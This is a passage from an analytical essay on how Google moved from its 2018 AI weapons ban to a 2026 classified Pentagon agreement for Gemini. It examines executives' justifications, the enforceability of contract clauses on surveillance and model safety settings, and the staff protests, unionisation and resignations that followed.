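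Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) also called for laws instead of voluntary guidelines. It added that Google's workers could cite the old guidelines when they objected to a project, whether or not the company followed them. Google had also cited them when it withdrew from JEDI. But Human Rights Watch overstated the old guidelines when it said they banned AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, because the clause covered only surveillance that violated international norms.

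Some critics suspected that the change was political. EPIC noted that it came soon after President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information. The timing is consistent with a political motive, but it is weak evidence on its own because Walker had been citing foreign competition since before the election.

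Senator Edward Markey and two colleagues, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, asked the most useful questions in a letter to Sundar Pichai on 19 February (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked why Google had removed the limits and whether it was already developing or deploying anything that could count as a weapon or as surveillance in violation of international norms. They also asked for a detailed account of how Google would carry out the promised oversight and testing. Last, they asked whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any AI development that conflicted with the 2018 principles. If Google had agreed, the old list would still have triggered extra scrutiny, though it would no longer have been a ban. The senators requested written answers by 7 March.

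### Did the principles change?

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview published on 27 April 2025, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, given that Google had agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. Hassabis said no. He acknowledged that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, but a few sentences later he said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He explained that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and said that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

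Turner, who left the company in June 2026, compared this with the post Hassabis had signed eleven weeks before the interview appeared. He wrote, "Both statements cannot be true" (Turner, 2026, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*).

Turner is right about the texts. Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed" is not true of the published principles. He fairly described the parts that survived, since both versions include the weighing of benefits and risks and the phrase about international law. But the 2018 weapons clause applied whatever the benefits were, and someone who read only his summary would not know it had existed. He had just mentioned an update, so the kindest reading is that he meant the values behind the rules had not changed.

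Turner himself slightly overstates Hassabis's role when he writes that Hassabis "removed" the prohibitions. Hassabis co-signed the announcement, but that does not establish who made the decision.

Hassabis also told Perrigo that he thought Google should do custom work in fields such as cyber defense and biosecurity, where he believed it was the best in the world and had a moral duty to help. He treated widely available AI differently, because anyone can already use open models for anything. Google did not add a rule to its principles confining custom military work to defensive fields, though such a rule would be a real limit, and perhaps a better one than the old list.

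Turner's deeper objection is that weighing benefits against harms is "not a principle", because you commit to a principle beforehand so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. That seems too strict, since a company that promises to weigh the harms and then ignores them has broken its word. But outsiders will seldom be able to tell when this has happened.

Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest in early 2026 to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, and its proposal was among those selected. It withdrew on 11 February, officially for lack of "resourcing", but according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's reviewers can evidently still stop a military project without a written ban, but the 2018 clause might well have kept Google from entering the contest.

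## How did Walker justify the classified Pentagon agreement of 2026?

Google's reviewers could judge the drone contest because they knew what the technology was for. On 27 April 2026, eleven weeks after withdrawing from the contest, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", which gives reviewers much less to judge. In a memo to staff, Walker gave some good reasons for working with armed forces, but they do little to justify the terms Google had accepted.

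### From the 2025 contract to classified networks

The agreement amended an existing contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI agents for national security missions, for up to $200 million each (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Contract records described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that the companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

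Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for more than 3 million personnel, in December 2025. Grok and ChatGPT arrived only the following August, Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In March 2026 Google began supplying agents for unclassified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said "then we'll get to classified and top secret", according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

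By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its services from government use. OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic's case was still undecided in April, but in August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against the company were "illegal and baseless".

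Google seems to have asked for limits too. Staff organizers quoted in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) said the company had proposed wording to prevent Gemini's use for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

The organizers thought nobody could enforce such limits. In a letter on 27 April, they asked Sundar Pichai to reject all classified work because harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Reports put the number of signatures at more than 560, 580 or 600. The organizers' statement that Monday said more than 600, and the lower figures are probably earlier counts. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan the list had reached about 1,000.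 More than 20 directors and vice presidents had signed.

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

### What Walker told staff

The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* dates Walker's memo to Tuesday, 28 April. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* describes a note from him midway through an internal newsletter sent on Monday. The articles quote different sentences, so he may have written twice. But Transformer called the newsletter note the closest thing to an announcement, and Nolan's researcher knew of only one memo. A single note sent late on Monday in California, when it was already Tuesday in London, would fit both accounts.

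Whichever is right, Walker apparently did not tell staff that Google had signed. Transformer found no mention of a coming deal in the newsletter, and the researcher said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge one. Employees learned of the agreement from news stories shared in group chats. In the sentence the Financial Times quotes, Walker was proud of Google's history with defense departments and did not mention the new contract, so the word "proud" in the paper's headline needs some care.

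Walker gave that history as one of his reasons. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, and he said he believed it was important to support national security "in a thoughtful and responsible way". This fits what he had said in 2019, but it is an odd reason for accepting broader terms than before, because from 2018 to early 2025 Google did its military work under a rule against weapons. In those years it also let Maven lapse and stayed out of JEDI.

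Walker added that Google had done classified work before, citing cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare. Healthcare is an odd example of classified work, but a Google spokesperson gave a similar list that week as covering both classified and unclassified projects, so Walker's list may also have been mixed. The precedent is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Google should never do classified work, but most of the staff's worry was about not knowing what the Pentagon would do with Gemini. Google knows what a translation system for diplomats is for, even if it never sees a document, but it doesn't know how a general-purpose model will be used when it supplies one for any lawful purpose.

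Walker's best argument was that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". The Intercept's records partly support this. Under the 2025 contract, Google was to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, lead seminars on responsible AI, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of future models. A company that refused to work with the Pentagon would not have these chances to influence it. But the Pentagon can ignore advice, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Whether a technology is "responsible" also depends on how the customer uses it, and Google had just given up most of its say over how the Pentagon would use its technology.

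Walker also pointed out that governments can already use open-source AI on their own systems, including for national security. Google had released an open model, Gemma 4, three weeks earlier. Google cannot see what an army does with a model it has downloaded, so the loss of oversight that worried the staff was not entirely new.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about democracies. If open models serve the Pentagon nearly as well as Gemini does, the agreement adds little to security. If Gemini is much better, Google is giving the Pentagon something it could not have downloaded, and shares responsibility for how the Pentagon uses it. The agreement also commits Google to help with the model's safety settings, which the publisher of an open model does not have to do.

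Finally, Walker wrote that Google's military work would be "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs", which he called in the newsletter a "consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". At the time, that consensus consisted of OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, in which Google was investing up to $40 billion, had refused. Within days the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), although the Miami Herald reported that some did not yet have formal contracts.

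All these companies had seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, so their agreement is less a sign that the terms were good than that refusing was dangerous and would not have kept AI off classified networks. Walker's argument would have been franker and stronger if he had said this, though the Pentagon would have found it harder to punish two large suppliers than one if Google had also refused.

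### What the contract lets Google refuse

In the memo, Walker acknowledged that AI tools are "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly uses similar wording, stating that Google's AI is "not intended for, and should not be used for" those purposes. The clause counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons.

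Walker described the clause fairly, but a reader could easily mistake it for a ban. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that the clause's "should not" differs from "shall not" and "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

The agreement also has a provision on safety settings, the filters that make a model decline certain requests. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* says the provision lets the government request changes. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which relies on The Information's original report, says Google agreed to make the changes. Bullock read the provision as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing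 something lawful.

Suppose a military intelligence office wants to use Gemini to build profiles of Americans from location records it has bought from data brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that current law allows the government to buy such data and analyze it with AI. The "should not" clause would give Google grounds to complain, but Google probably wouldn't know about the work, because it can't see what happens on a closed network. If a filter blocked the work, the office could ask Google to change the filter. Google might then guess the purpose, but it would have no right to stop a lawful operation. It could argue, or it could decline to renew the contract as it did with Maven.

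The clause is also ambiguous because, in both the contract and Google's public statements, the words "without appropriate human oversight" come after both surveillance and weapons. They most naturally apply only to weapons, but a government lawyer could argue that mass surveillance is acceptable too if a human supervises it. The clause also wouldn't cover software that finds targets for an officer to approve, provided the officer's approval counted as "appropriate" oversight, which the reported terms don't define.

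Pentagon officials said they did not want to carry out mass surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons, but would not let private companies have the final say. They had a principled reason, since voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Google. That argument is persuasive against giving a supplier the power to switch off a model during an operation, but much less so against limits that both sides agree in advance, because a government that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else.

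If lawfulness is the only binding limit, the content of the law matters a great deal. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing rules for military AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule" intended to keep the humans who supervise AI weapons from approving strikes automatically.

### The comparison with OpenAI

Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's. The published parts of OpenAI's contract also appeared to lack anything like Google's commitment on safety settings, and OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on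 the available evidence.

Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances. The records The Intercept published in September do not settle whether they do. In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals, but both parties said these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision. The government completely blacked out a section of OpenAI's February amendment titled "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google, but those did not include the classified agreement. Judging from extracts of the two companies' agreements, Google's terms look weaker for now.

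Google replied that it was giving the Pentagon "API access to our commercial models" on industry-standard terms, and called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Google was arguing that it was providing the Pentagon with a product other customers also use, and was not building it a weapon. It also repeated its commitment to the "consensus" on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

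Google's exit from the drone contest shows that it acts on the distinction between selling a general model and building a weapon. But The Next Web argued that this distinction may be meaningless on a classified network.

That goes too far for the present. Nolan's DeepMind researcher said that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a drone, so access to one is far from a finished weapon. He was more worried that the agreement would set the terms for better models later. Google's reply is less convincing on oversight. A company that offers an API can normally screen the requests it receives, and most people would expect this protection from "API access", but Google loses it on a closed military network.

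### What happened after April

On 5 May, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognize two unions. They wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give employees the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind had backed the bid. The rest of the staff had not voted, so the figure shows little about their views. Google said the request was at a very early stage and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

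Several people resigned. Alex Turner, who had publicly called the agreement "shameful", left in June. A Google director also quit that month over the Pentagon contracts and said that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Two more DeepMind employees followed in October. One, the researcher Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's use of its AI and "limited visibility" into that use, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

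The other was Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on making power grids more efficient. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she stopped working the day after the April agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Liguori told the BBC that her employment contract barred her for life from criticizing Google. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reported that her case helped force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff.

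Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public sector contracts, including checks against its AI principles and acceptable use policies. That describes the review before Google signs a contract, but Kirsch's complaint was about what Google can see afterwards.

Google also continued to look for military work. In late October, Bloomberg reported that it was in talks to help protect the data behind Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, which the Pentagon expects to cost $185 billion. *Google is in talks to protect data for Trump's $185bn Golden Dome* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposed group of companies that would keep data flowing to the system's command software during an attack. Google's part would draw on its storage, networking and cybersecurity business.

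This is close to the cybersecurity work that Google promised to continue in 2018, even if the data would now serve a weapons system. Unlike the April agreement, it also has a definite purpose that reviewers could assess before Google signs anything. The talks were at an early stage, and a Pentagon official said there was no final decision on whether to form the group or who would join.
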